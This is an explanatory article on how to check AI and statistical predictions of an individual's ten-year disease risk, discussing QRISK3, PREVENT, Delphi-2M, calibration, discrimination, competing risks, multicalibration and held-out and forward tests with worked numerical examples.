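# Validating AI predictions about individuals ten years ahead

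## What a ten-year prediction about one person claims

A long-range individual prediction estimates the chance that something will happen to a particular person by a date years away. Doctors in preventive cardiology have relied on such estimates for more than three decades, using risk scores that calculate a patient's ten-year risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and similar facts. AI systems now produce such estimates for a much wider range of outcomes. For example, a 50-year-old woman might enter her details into one of these systems in December 2026 and read that her ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 12%. She and her doctor would act on that number within weeks, but no one would know the full ten-year outcome until December 2036.

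For a woman her age, 12% is high. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the American Heart Association's current risk equations, called PREVENT, on hypothetical patients. A 50-year-old woman with average risk factors had a predicted risk of about 2%. Raising her systolic blood pressure to 200, with everything else average, increased the risk only to 8.2%. The risk was close to 12% when she had diabetes, moderately reduced kidney function and a severely raised level of protein in her urine, all at once. PREVENT's main outcome also includes heart failure, though, so its 12% and the 12% on her screen cover slightly different outcomes.

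### What someone has to fix before checking it

The first thing to establish about a ten-year prediction is which events count as the outcome, and this can be unclear from how people describe it. QRISK3, a ten-year score built from English general-practice records, covers more than the "heart attack or stroke" it is often said to predict. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) reports 363,565 events, of which 42% were angina and 14% were transient ischaemic attacks (brief "mini-strokes"). Heart attacks and ischaemic strokes together made up less than half. A quarter of all the events appeared only in the family doctor's records, so a later check against hospital and death records alone would miss them and make the score appear to overestimate risk.

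The horizon and the starting date are easier, but someone still has to write them down. If the woman returns in 2028 with a new blood test and gets 15%, that is a second prediction with its own deadline in 2038, and the first is still scored as it was made.

Treatment causes the most trouble, because it is unclear whether the 12% already allows for the chance that she later starts a statin. The QRISK3 developers excluded anyone taking statins at entry but kept following the 8.8% of patients who started later. The predicted risks therefore describe people under the ordinary care of the time, some of it preventive. Doctors tend to read the number as the risk without treatment, which is what they need when deciding whether to treat. If the treatment works, the untreated risk is higher than the quoted one. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, discuss this gap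 under the name "treatment drop-in", which means that people in the data start treatment after the prediction and before the outcome.

A person's ten-year risk of death can differ greatly depending on how the prediction accounts for later treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) estimates this risk for a 50-year-old, using data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis. If nobody received a kidney transplant, the risk was 59–62%. With transplants at the rate of those years, it was about 43%. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%. All three are reasonable answers to a patient who asks about the next ten years. But anyone who checked the no-transplant figure against actual deaths in a country that performs transplants would wrongly conclude that the model had failed.

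### Three sorts of predictor

QRISK3 and PREVENT are single-disease scores. Their developers chose the outcome and at most a couple of dozen predictors, fitted a regression, and published a formula. The same inputs always give the same output, and the paper behind each score contains most of what someone needs to check it.

Other models learn from whole health or life histories. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank research cohort. Delphi-2M uses a modified version of the architecture behind chatbots, and it treats a person's diagnoses, each with the age at which it was made, roughly as a language model treats words. It uses the sequence so far to compute a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death.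 To simulate one possible future, for up to 20 years, it draws a next event and a waiting time from those rates, adds them to the record and repeats. A person's ten-year risk of heart disease is then the share of many such futures in which heart disease appears within ten years.

Unlike purpose-built risk tools, general language models were not designed to predict heart disease, but anyone can ask one for a number. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which a language model read the health records of surgical patients. Its performance was moderate to strong in predicting intensive-care admission and death in hospital, and weaker in predicting lengths of stay. Those outcomes occur soon after the operation. For a ten-year question, the outcome, the deadline and the treatment assumption depend on what the user types, and rewording the question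 may produce a different figure. Often the model gives only advice. "Start the statin" implies a prediction that the patient will do better with the drug than without it, but it gives a checker much less to score than a figure would.

### Scoring a group of predictions

The woman will either have the event or not, and 12% allows for both, so her outcome alone can't show whether the number was right. The usual measures all need a group. Imagine 100 people whom researchers follow for ten full years. Fifty are at low risk and 2 of them have the event; thirty are at middling risk and 3 have it; twenty are at high risk and 5 have it. That makes 10 events. Four predictors gave these people their risks at the start:

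| Predictor | Risk given to low / middle / high group | Expected events | O:E ratio | Calibration slope | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% / 10% / 25% | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.084 |
| B | 8% / 20% / 50% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.100 |
| C | 1% / 6% / 38% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.088 |
| Same risk for all | 10% / 10% / 10% | 10 | 1.0 | none | 0.50 | 0.090 |

Discrimination is how well the predictions rank people who have the event above people who don't. It is usually measured by the AUC, also called the c-statistic. Pairing each of the 10 people who had the event with each of the 90 who didn't makes 900 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the person with the event had the higher predicted risk and a half if the two were tied. The AUC is the average score per pair, which for Predictor A is 645/900, or 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

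Predictor B ranks the three groups correctly by their real risk, but the probability it gives each person is twice what it should be. It still has the same AUC as A, because the AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

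B lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the share of people who then have the event. The simplest check is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number expected. The expected number is the sum of everyone's predicted risks. B's predicted risks added up to 20 events and 10 happened, so its ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the predicted risks were too high on average. If the woman's 12% came from a predictor like B, her real risk is 6%, which is below the 10% threshold for statins. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) reports that threshold from the guidelines then in use in England and Wales.

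Predictor C gets the total right and is still badly off, since its low risks are too low and its high risks too high. The calibration slope picks this up. To get it, a statistician converts each predicted risk p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on those values. The slope is the coefficient. At 1 the spread of the risks is about right, below 1 they are too extreme, and above 1 they are too modest. C's slope is 0.50. (B's is 0.84 because doubling a risk of 25% moves it further in log-odds than doubling a risk of 4%.)

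The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the score reflects both ranking and calibration. Here, B orders the groups perfectly but scores worse than a predictor that gives all 100 people a 10% probability. Brier scores depend heavily on how common the event is, so they are good for comparing predictors on the same people but not much use across different groups.

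The AUC can be misleading too. Livingstone and colleagues measured QRISK3's AUC at 0.863 among women aged 25 to 84, but at 0.613 among those aged 75 to 84. Much of the overall figure comes from distinguishing older women from younger ones, which can be done using age alone. Any reported AUC therefore belongs next to that of a simple baseline, such as age and sex alone.

Real models fail in the same ways as B and C. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model for hospital deaths from COVID-19 that had an O:E ratio of 0.65 and a slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients, so its predicted risks were both too high and too extreme. The paper also describes EuroSCORE, a score for deaths after heart surgery. By 2011, EuroSCORE was predicting 7.6% mortality in Britain and Ireland when 2.8% of patients died, yet its AUC had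 not systematically declined over the decade.

### People who leave, and people who die of something else

Everyone in the invented cohort stayed for ten years. In real data, people change doctors or move abroad, or the study ends. Statisticians use the term censoring when researchers lose track of a person before the ten years are up and so don't know the outcome.

In another group of 100 people, 5 have a heart attack in the first five years. At the five-year mark, 45 of the others move away, and 5 of the 50 who remain have a heart attack in the second five years. Dividing 10 events by 100 people gives 10%, which assumes that none of the 45 movers had a heart attack in the second five years. Excluding the movers gives 10 out of 55, or 18%, which ignores the five years each of them went without one. The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids both mistakes. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, each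 person is counted for as long as the researchers know that person hasn't had the event. Each time an event occurs, the method multiplies the probability of having avoided it so far by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of people who have the event at that moment and n is the number under observation just before it. In this example, the calculation simplifies to two factors, 95/100 and 45/50. Their product is 0.855, so the observed ten-year risk is 14.5%. The method assumes that the people who left had the same risk afterwards as those who stayed.

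If the 45 die of cancer instead of moving, the arithmetic still gives 14.5%, but that answer is wrong for most purposes, because the dead cannot have heart attacks and only 10 of the original 100 people had one. Death from cancer is a competing event, meaning one that makes the predicted outcome impossible. The 14.5% would be the risk if nobody died of anything else first. The cumulative incidence estimate accounts for the deaths by applying the second period's 10% risk only to the half of the group still alive and free of a heart attack, which gives 5% plus half of 10%, or 10% in all.

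Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, show how much predictions can overstate risk when they ignore competing events such as death. Among 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease, the five-year Kaplan-Meier risks of kidney failure, of death before it, and of neither summed to 120% instead of 100%. The researchers also tested a widely recommended equation for predicting kidney failure. Its calibration looked excellent against Kaplan-Meier figures. But the tenth of patients with the highest predictions had an average predicted risk of 81%, while their observed risk was 58% when death was treated as a competing event. The first test missed this gap because the equation and the Kaplan-Meier figures both failed to account for death as a competing event.

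QRISK3's developers also censored people who died of other causes and checked the score against Kaplan-Meier estimates of risk. When Livingstone and colleagues accounted for those deaths, the score over-predicted risk in older people and people with several illnesses. The over-prediction should be small for a 50-year-old in fair health, since few such people die of other causes within ten years.

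### The delay

If a developer freezes a model today, the first people to use it will reach their ten-year horizon in December 2036. If the developer retrains the model, the ten-year wait starts again. Using older models doesn't solve the problem, because any model that already has ten-year results was trained on data from people who joined the dataset long ago.

Even the established ten-year scores are based largely on people followed for less than ten years. QRISK3's patients entered between 1998 and the end of 2015, when the data stopped, so only those who joined by the end of 2005 could be followed for a full decade. About 27% were, and the median follow-up was 4.4 years. The ten-year figure combines people followed for different lengths of time, much as a Kaplan-Meier curve does. Recent entrants inform only the early years, while the estimates for the final years come entirely from people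 who joined early, with the diets, smoking habits and medicines of that time. PREVENT's baseline surveys similarly ran from 1992 to 2017, and *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* gives a mean follow-up of 4.8 years. Delphi-2M was trained on volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, using records up to the middle of 2020, and its test on later events in the same cohort covered only one year, from July 2021 to July 2022.

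In the meantime, other kinds of evidence can answer narrower questions. Theory can establish what any test could reveal about one person's probability. Developers can test a model on people from the same source and period whom they kept out of training (a held-out test), on people who entered the data later (temporal validation), or on people who live somewhere else (external validation). They can also recalibrate an old model on recent data and see how much of its error disappears. They can check predictions against early events, since some heart attacks happen in the first year or two, or against a surrogate outcome, an early measurement such as cholesterol that stands in for the late event and can be available within months. Randomized trials can compare people who receive a prediction or advice with people who don't, which matters because someone who is told her risk is 12% may change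 what she does. With a language model, researchers can run a backtest, in which they ask it to predict past events as if they hadn't happened yet, but the model may already have been exposed to the outcomes, a problem called leakage.

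## What theory says can be tested about an individual's probability

If a model gives a woman a 12% risk, her own outcome can't test that prediction, because a single outcome can refute only a prediction of 0% or 100%. Testing anything in between requires counting events among many people, and a small group gives only a rough answer. If 100 people each have a 12% risk, about 12 should have the event, but chance could easily produce anything from 6 to 18. Among 10,000 such people, the number of events would usually fall between about 1,136 and 1,264.

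A margin of error around the individual's figure doesn't help. Three researchers on violence risk tried to calculate one, in an example that the statistician Philip Dawid discusses in *On Individual Risk* (2014). They imagined a card player who wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. They calculated a 95% interval of 74–76% for 10,000 deals and 12–99% for a single deal. Dawid objects that the success rate in one deal can only be 0% or 100%, so the single-deal interval describes nothing. The chance of winning that deal is still 75%.

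### One person, many groups

Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they attach it to groups or to individuals. On the frequency account, a probability is the share of events in a long run of similar cases, so 12% is a fact about people like the woman. On the personal account, it expresses the odds at which someone with certain information would bet, and the bet can be about her alone. Propensity accounts treat it as a tendency in the individual case, like arsenic's tendency to kill. Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure such a tendency without going back to frequencies.

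Estimating a person's probability from frequencies raises the reference class problem, because the same person belongs to many groups with different rates. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his failure rate in other exams or other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are sensible, but they will usually differ. Using every known fact about Karl doesn't solve the problem, because the group of matching people shrinks until only Karl is left. There is also little evidence that the rate stabilizes as the group shrinks.

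*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that we construct probabilities, and that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". That may be right as philosophy, but a patient who gets 6% from one risk calculator and 14% from another still has to decide whether to take a statin.

### Calibrated models that disagree

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women of the same age, 100 have a heart attack within ten years. One model predicts a 10% risk for every woman. Another uses a blood test and predicts 18% for the 500 women with a high result and 2% for the rest. Of the women with a high result, 90 have a heart attack, as do 10 of the others. Both models are therefore perfectly calibrated, even though one predicts a 10% risk for a woman with a high result and the other predicts 18%.

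The Brier score can distinguish these two models. When everyone in a group is given a predicted risk p and a share p of them has the event, the average squared error is p(1 − p). The first model therefore scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900. The blood-test model scores the average of 0.18 × 0.82 and 0.02 × 0.98, which is 0.0836. A lower score is better, so the blood-test model is the better one.

A third model uses family history instead of the blood test and also gives half the women 18% and half 2%. The table divides the women into four groups of 250.

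| Blood test | Family history | Heart attacks | Same risk for all | Blood-test model | Family-history model | Both models after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 85 (34%) | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| High | No | 5 (2%) | 10% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| Normal | Yes | 5 (2%) | 10% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Normal | No | 5 (2%) | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Brier score** | | | 0.0900 | 0.0836 | 0.0836 | 0.0772 |

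The blood-test and family-history models are both perfectly calibrated, with the same Brier score and the same AUC of 0.72. But their predictions differ by 16 percentage points for half of the women, and none of those measures is a reason to prefer either model.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Each of these models fails when checked on the other's groups. Among the 500 women with a family history, the blood-test model predicts an average risk of 10%, but 18% have a heart attack. Dawid describes a series of checks that work this way. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average but fails a check on the odd-numbered days alone. He shows that if two forecasters use the same information and pass every check that can be built from it, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This holds only in the limit. Changing the forecasts for a finite number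 of people wouldn't cause a forecaster to fail any check, so the result doesn't determine any one person's risk.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a version for finite data, called multicalibration. The developer specifies a collection of groups, which can overlap. Each group must contain at least a set fraction of the population, and a person's record must show whether she belongs. A model is multicalibrated if, in every group, the people it gives a risk of about v have an average true probability close to v, apart from a small fraction of exceptions. The paper gives an algorithm that can learn such a model from people's records and outcomes, or correct an existing model without making it less accurate.

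In the invented cohort, this demand would almost settle the risk given to a woman with a high blood test and no family history. The model must give the 500 women without a family history an average risk of 2%. If it gave 0% to those with normal tests, the average for the 250 women like her couldn't be more than 4%. But the demand applies only to the groups in the collection. If the developer had listed the blood-test groups and left out family history, the blood-test model would pass while giving her 18%.

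*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) approaches the same goal through an audit. In its hypothetical example, a medical board checks a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes that a computer has drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if no test in an agreed class can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones by more than a small margin.

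The strength of the audit depends on what the board can see:

- only the files and outcomes
- the program's prediction for each patient as well
- its answers about any other patient the board cares to invent
- the program's code

Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the second kind of audit is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The third and fourth are harder to pass and, under plausible assumptions about computation, can require far larger models. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors need to be able to query a program, not just see its historical predictions.

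Both guarantees apply to the population that supplied the data. A model could be multicalibrated in thousands of groups of patients who joined a database by 2016. If heart attack rates then halved everywhere, its predictions would be about double the actual rates in all of those groups.

### Reconciling two models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) argues that when two models disagree about many people, the disagreement shows where to look for an error. The procedure starts by finding the people for whom one model's risk is higher than the other's by more than a chosen margin. For the 250 women in the table with a high test and no family history, the blood-test model predicts 45 heart attacks and the family-history model predicts 5. At least one model must be wrong about this group, and because 5 heart attacks happened, it is the blood-test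 model.

The procedure then lowers the blood-test model's risks in that group by 16 points. This reduces the model's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, 0.25 × 0.16², or 0.0064. Next, the procedure corrects the family-history model in the same way for women with a family history and a normal test. The two models now give each woman the same risk, and both have a Brier score of 0.0772. In general, every correction reduces squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end. Roth and colleagues conclude that two people who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing substantially about a large share of the population.

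In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues tried the procedure on pairs of similarly accurate models, using five standard datasets on subjects such as reoffending and credit. The models quickly became almost identical.

Models can agree and still be wrong, as Roth and colleagues stress. In the table, both corrected models give 18% to the women with a high test and a family history, whose real rate is 34%. The procedure never tests the predictions for those women, because the models agreed about them from the start. The corrected risks also add up to 60 heart attacks, when 100 happened. The correction improved each model's Brier score but worsened its O:E ratio from 1.0 to 1.67. Someone would have to run an ordinary calibration check to find this underestimate.

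The models may still disagree about a small share of people after the procedure. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, a man called Kasey, and can say nothing about his true probability. But because such cases are few, an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use the prediction most favourable to the person.

The data requirements matter more for ten-year forecasts. Neither model can have learned from the outcomes used, and the sample must represent the population of interest. The theoretical bound on sample size is also large. For the two models to agree within 5 points on all but a tenth of the population, its main term is 3.2 million people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst case, and real models may need far fewer. But each person needs a known ten-year outcome, so anyone reconciling two AI systems in December 2026 has to use people whose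 predictions date from 2016 or earlier.

### How far one patient's risk can move

Realistic models of ten-year risk can also differ greatly in their predictions. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of about 3.86 million English patients to build a series of cardiovascular models. Model A had the same predictors as QRISK2, the version of QRISK that English doctors were using. The researchers then added QRISK3's extra predictors, other known risk factors such as alcohol abuse and anxiety, the date each patient entered the data, and the patient's region. The final model, Model F, also replaced missing measurements with plausible individual values instead of averages for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

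| Risk under Model A | Model A's average 95% confidence interval | Middle 95% of risks under Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 9–10% | 9.1–9.9% | 4.4–16.3% |
| Men, 9–10% | 9.2–9.8% | 4.6–15.8% |
| Women, 19–20% | 18.8–20.2% | 9.7–34.4% |
| Men, 19–20% | 18.9–20.2% | 10.4–32.1% |

The confidence intervals are narrow because they cover only the uncertainty from fitting Model A to a limited sample, not the uncertainty about which predictors to include. The c-statistic, the usual measure of discrimination, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 in women and from 0.84 to 0.85 in men. But many patients near the 10% threshold for statins would have received different advice. Of the women with a risk of 10–11% under Model A, 57% fell below 10% under Model F, and of those at 9–10%, 29% rose to 10% or more.

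A similar c-statistic doesn't make the models equally good, since it doesn't measure calibration. The largest source of disagreement was the patient's entry date, which captured a fall in cardiovascular disease of about 4% a year. Later data could settle that part of the disagreement. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020) checked patients who joined from 2010 onwards and found that a model without the trend substantially over-predicted their risk. Other differences came from adding predictors, which changes the group a patient is compared with. The 2019 study couldn't add diet or physical activity because the database lacked them, so the full disagreement is probably larger.

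### Chance and error

Some of the uncertainty about the woman is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and no model could remove it. The rest is epistemic, meaning that better data or methods could reduce it. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the epistemic part into three. Estimation uncertainty comes from a limited sample, model uncertainty from choices such as the type of model, and applicability uncertainty from differences in measurement and between populations.

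More training data mainly reduces the variation in predictions that comes from the choice of training sample. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When the modelling choices, measurements and training hospitals varied too, the span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. The average AUC stayed at 0.92–0.93. These models diagnosed existing disease, so the results don't reflect how treatments and disease rates could change over ten years. A language model can add further error by giving different figures when asked the same question again.

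Even a large sample may contain too few events to support a decision. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, tested a rule for judging when a model of infant death has enough data to identify the babies whose risk is above a referral threshold. After 300,000 births, the rule hadn't certified the model's decisions, although the model's performance on later births was stable.

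The Brier score can be split in the same way, into the average of p(1 − p), where p is the real rate among people with the same recorded facts, plus the average squared gap between the prediction and p. In the invented cohort, a model that predicted the real rate in all four groups would score 0.0708. The blood-test model scores 0.0836, so adding family history could remove 0.0128 of its error.

But 0.0708 is a floor only for someone who knows just those two facts. A scan might divide the women at 34% into some who are almost certain to have a heart attack and others who are almost certain not to. Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which half of all people are certain to have an event, the other half are certain not to, and no feasible calculation can tell them apart. The best available prediction is then 50% for everyone, and the outcomes look exactly like coin tosses. Simulations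 can estimate the floor, as one has for predicting births, but only by assuming how much of the outcome is chance. Outcomes alone can't show that a model has reached the floor, but they can show that it hasn't if another model scores reliably better on new people from the same population.

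## Tests on held-out records from the past

Developers can test ten-year predictions without waiting ten years by using old records whose outcomes are already known. In a held-out test, a developer sets some people's records aside, trains the model on the rest, and compares its predictions for the people set aside with what happened to them. With records that go back to 1998, a developer can score hundreds of thousands of ten-year predictions in a day.

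Testing on held-out records matters because a flexible model can fit coincidences in its training data. If the only three left-handed dentists in the data all had heart attacks, the model may predict a high risk for every left-handed dentist. This improves its score on the training data but not its predictions for other people.

Two mistakes can make a model look more accurate than it is. One is to split people with linked outcomes between the training data and the hidden group. If a father is in the training data and the mother of his child is among the hidden people, a model that predicts births may infer her outcome from his. The other is to use the same hidden people both to choose a model and to report its accuracy. Among 1,000 versions of a model, some will score well on those people by luck, so the best score will be partly luck. A fair test therefore needs three sets of people: one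 for training, one for choosing between versions, and one for the final score.

### QRISK3's hidden practices

To validate QRISK3, Hippisley-Cox and colleagues held out whole general practices rather than individual patients. They randomly assigned 981 English practices to development and the other 328 to validation. The validation practices had 2.67 million eligible patients, of whom 728,704 had at least ten years of follow-up.

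Among the women, the average predicted ten-year risk was 4.7% and the observed risk was 5.8%. Among the men, the figures were 6.4% and 7.5%. That gives O:E ratios of 1.23 and 1.17, so the predicted risks were too low on average. The developers still describe the score as well calibrated, because when they sorted patients into ten groups by predicted risk, the predicted and observed risks were close within each group.

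Both findings could be right if the patients who left their practices differed from those who stayed. A Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes they did not. If younger women moved more often, the later years of the estimate would come mostly from older women, and the overall figure would be too high. This would matter less within each of the ten groups, whose members have similar risks. But this is only a possible explanation, and a gap of one percentage point is large when the average risk is about 5%.

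The c-statistic was 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men, but only 0.70 in women with type 2 diabetes. The developers estimated that in a new practice, the true figure for women could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.96.

QRISK3's new predictors were also tested on the held-out patients. Adding conditions such as migraine and severe mental illness to the older QRISK2 predictors left the c-statistic almost unchanged. But it moved 11,554 patients above the 10% treatment threshold, and their observed risk was 12.2%, so the higher predictions were justified. It also moved 10,948 patients below the threshold. Their observed risk was 10.3%, so they were borderline cases who strictly belonged above it.

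The test was a little easier than real use because it could include cholesterol results from after a patient's entry date, which a doctor using the score in a clinic would not have. Only about 40% of the patients had a cholesterol ratio on record, and the researchers estimated the rest statistically. Where a patient had several results, they used the one closest to the entry date, even if it came later, as long as it preceded any diagnosis of cardiovascular disease and any statin prescription. This mild leakage probably had little effect because the score depends so heavily on age.

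### How Delphi-2M draws a future

QRISK3 predicts one outcome, whereas Delphi-2M, the model trained on UK Biobank records, covers more than 1,000 diseases and has to predict which comes next and when. To do this, Shmatko and colleagues' program draws a random waiting time for every disease and for death, with shorter waits more likely where the model's rate is higher. The shortest wait determines the next event and its timing. The program then discards the other waits and draws again with updated rates.

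Suppose only three things can happen to a man next: heart disease, at a rate of 0.02 a year, diabetes, at 0.01, and death, at 0.01. The rates total 0.04, so the average wait until one of them happens is 1/0.04, or 25 years. The chance that heart disease comes first is 0.02/0.04, or one half. The chance that he would develop heart disease within a year, if nothing else happened first, is 1 − e^(−0.02), or just under 2%. When death has the shortest wait, the simulated life ends and no later disease can occur. The method therefore accounts for death as a competing event, unlike QRISK3.

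These formulas assume the rates stay constant between events. That is reasonable over a few months, but a healthy person may go 15 years without a diagnosis while getting older. The researchers therefore added artificial "no event" entries to each record, about one every five years, so the model would recalculate the rates during long healthy periods.

They trained the model on records up to the end of June 2020 from 402,799 participants, and held out another 100,639 participants. They then ran several tests, which differ greatly in how far ahead the model had to predict.

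| Test | Time between the last record used and the outcome | Date of the outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants, full record | Often weeks or months | Up to June 2020 | Average AUC about 0.76 |
| Held-out participants, ten-year gap | At least ten years | Up to June 2020 | Average AUC about 0.70 |
| Held-out participants, simulated from age 60 | Up to 20 years | Up to June 2020 | 17% of diagnoses correct in the first year, under 14% after 20 years |
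| UK Biobank, after a cut-off date | One to two years | July 2021 to July 2022 | Average AUC 0.69 |
| Denmark, after a cut-off date | One to two years | 2017 | Average AUC 0.67 |

### Held-out people and simulated futures

Shmatko and colleagues' AUC of 0.76 isn't comparable with QRISK3's 0.88. They compared people who developed a disease only with people of the same sex in the same five-year age band, so predictions from age and sex alone would have an AUC close to 0.5. QRISK3's figure includes many easy comparisons between 80-year-olds and 30-year-olds.

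The 0.76 overstates the model's predictive ability for other reasons too. Many diagnoses are easier to predict because they follow from an illness that doctors are already investigating. Death is among the events the model predicts best, with an AUC of 0.97. In one person's record, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten-thousandfold, but a doctor would also expect that patient to die soon. The researchers also used the held-out participants to choose the model's settings, so the score may include some of the luck described above, although the effect should be small with 100,639 people.

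In a harder test with a ten-year gap, the researchers removed all records from the ten years before each person's diagnosis and had the model rank that person using the older records. The average AUC fell only to 0.70, so diagnoses from more than a decade earlier do contain information about later disease. AUC measures how well the model ranks people, however, and the researchers checked calibration on predictions made less than a year before the outcome. Those predicted rates closely matched the observed ones, but this doesn't establish that 12% of people with a predicted ten-year risk of 12% go on to have the disease.

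The simulations come closer to a long-range forecast. For about 63,600 held-out participants, the researchers gave the model each person's full record up to age 60 and generated one future per person. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and after 20 years, fewer than 14% were. Predictions based only on age and sex were correct 12–13% of the time, so the model's advantage shrank from four or five percentage points to less than two.

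The percentages are low partly because each person had just one simulated future. Even perfect probabilities would produce many wrong guesses. If a man's risk of a disease is 14%, a simulation in which he gets it will be wrong 86% of the time. The simulations did better for groups. They reproduced how common each disease was at ages 70 to 75, and the differences between smokers and non-smokers and between heavier and lighter people. A health service planning hospital beds could use forecasts like these even if they added little for any one patient.

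Another problem with the 20-year comparison is that it leaves out people who died in its first years. UK Biobank started recruiting in 2006, and the records stop in June 2020, so anyone with a record from age 60 to age 80 must have turned 60 by June 2000, at least five years before joining. The longest simulations were therefore scored only against people who lived long enough to join.

### Forward tests and learned biases

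For the forward tests, the researchers set a cut-off date, ignored the following year, and scored the predictions on the year after that. Skipping a year prevents a diagnosis already under way at the cut-off from counting as a successful forecast. The UK test used 471,057 participants who were alive in July 2020. The model had been trained on earlier records from most of them, but not on the later diagnoses used in the test.

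The Danish test also used new people. The researchers applied the model without retraining to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, using records up to the start of 2016. Although the Danish registers had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight, the average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in Britain. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country also tended to be easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76. This is good evidence that most of the patterns aren't peculiar to UK Biobank. But the Danish outcomes occurred in 2017, before the British training records ended, so the test didn't check the model on a later period.

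Both forward tests covered a single year of outcomes. The ten-year and 20-year results all come from the same period as the training data, and no test has yet compared Delphi-2M's ten-year forecasts with ten years of later events. Its comparisons with established medical tools also covered short horizons, of up to 24 months, although two of those tools, the cardiovascular scores QRISK3 and PREVENT, predict risk over ten years. In these comparisons, Delphi-2M performed about as well as clinical risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, better than the usual indices for death, and worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c, for diabetes.

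Shmatko and colleagues also looked for patterns that came from how UK Biobank collected its data. Participants had to be alive to join, at about 40 to 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Deaths then appear abruptly at the age of joining, when staff also recorded smoking, alcohol and weight. A model could easily attribute the jump in deaths to those entries. To prevent this, the researchers shifted the entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They note that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

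Missing records caused a larger distortion. Many participants lacked either linked hospital records or records from their family doctor. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model's predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who had other hospital records. For example, hospitals supplied 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times higher in people with any other hospital data. Part of the difference is real, because people who have been to hospital are sicker on average, but the rest is due to whose records the researchers had.

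This kind of error improves a model's score on a held-out test, because the held-out participants have the same gaps in their records as the training participants and the model can use those gaps as clues. In a clinic with complete records for everyone, the model would lose those clues and some of its accuracy.

### Successors in 2026

Developers have since built similar models on much larger databases. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on simulating the course of intensive-care patients, describes two of them. DT-Transformer adapts Delphi-2M's design to the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, and predicts which of 896 disease categories a patient's next diagnosis will fall into. CoMET uses the records of 118 million patients from 310 health systems. Databases of this size help with rare diseases, but the records still come from the past.

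According to Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes*, ALADYNOULLI (*Nature*, 2026) reduces 348 diseases to 21 "signatures", patterns of diseases that tend to develop together, and combines them with a person's age and genetic risk. The signatures were very similar in three separate collections of records, covering more than 683,000 people in all, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one database.

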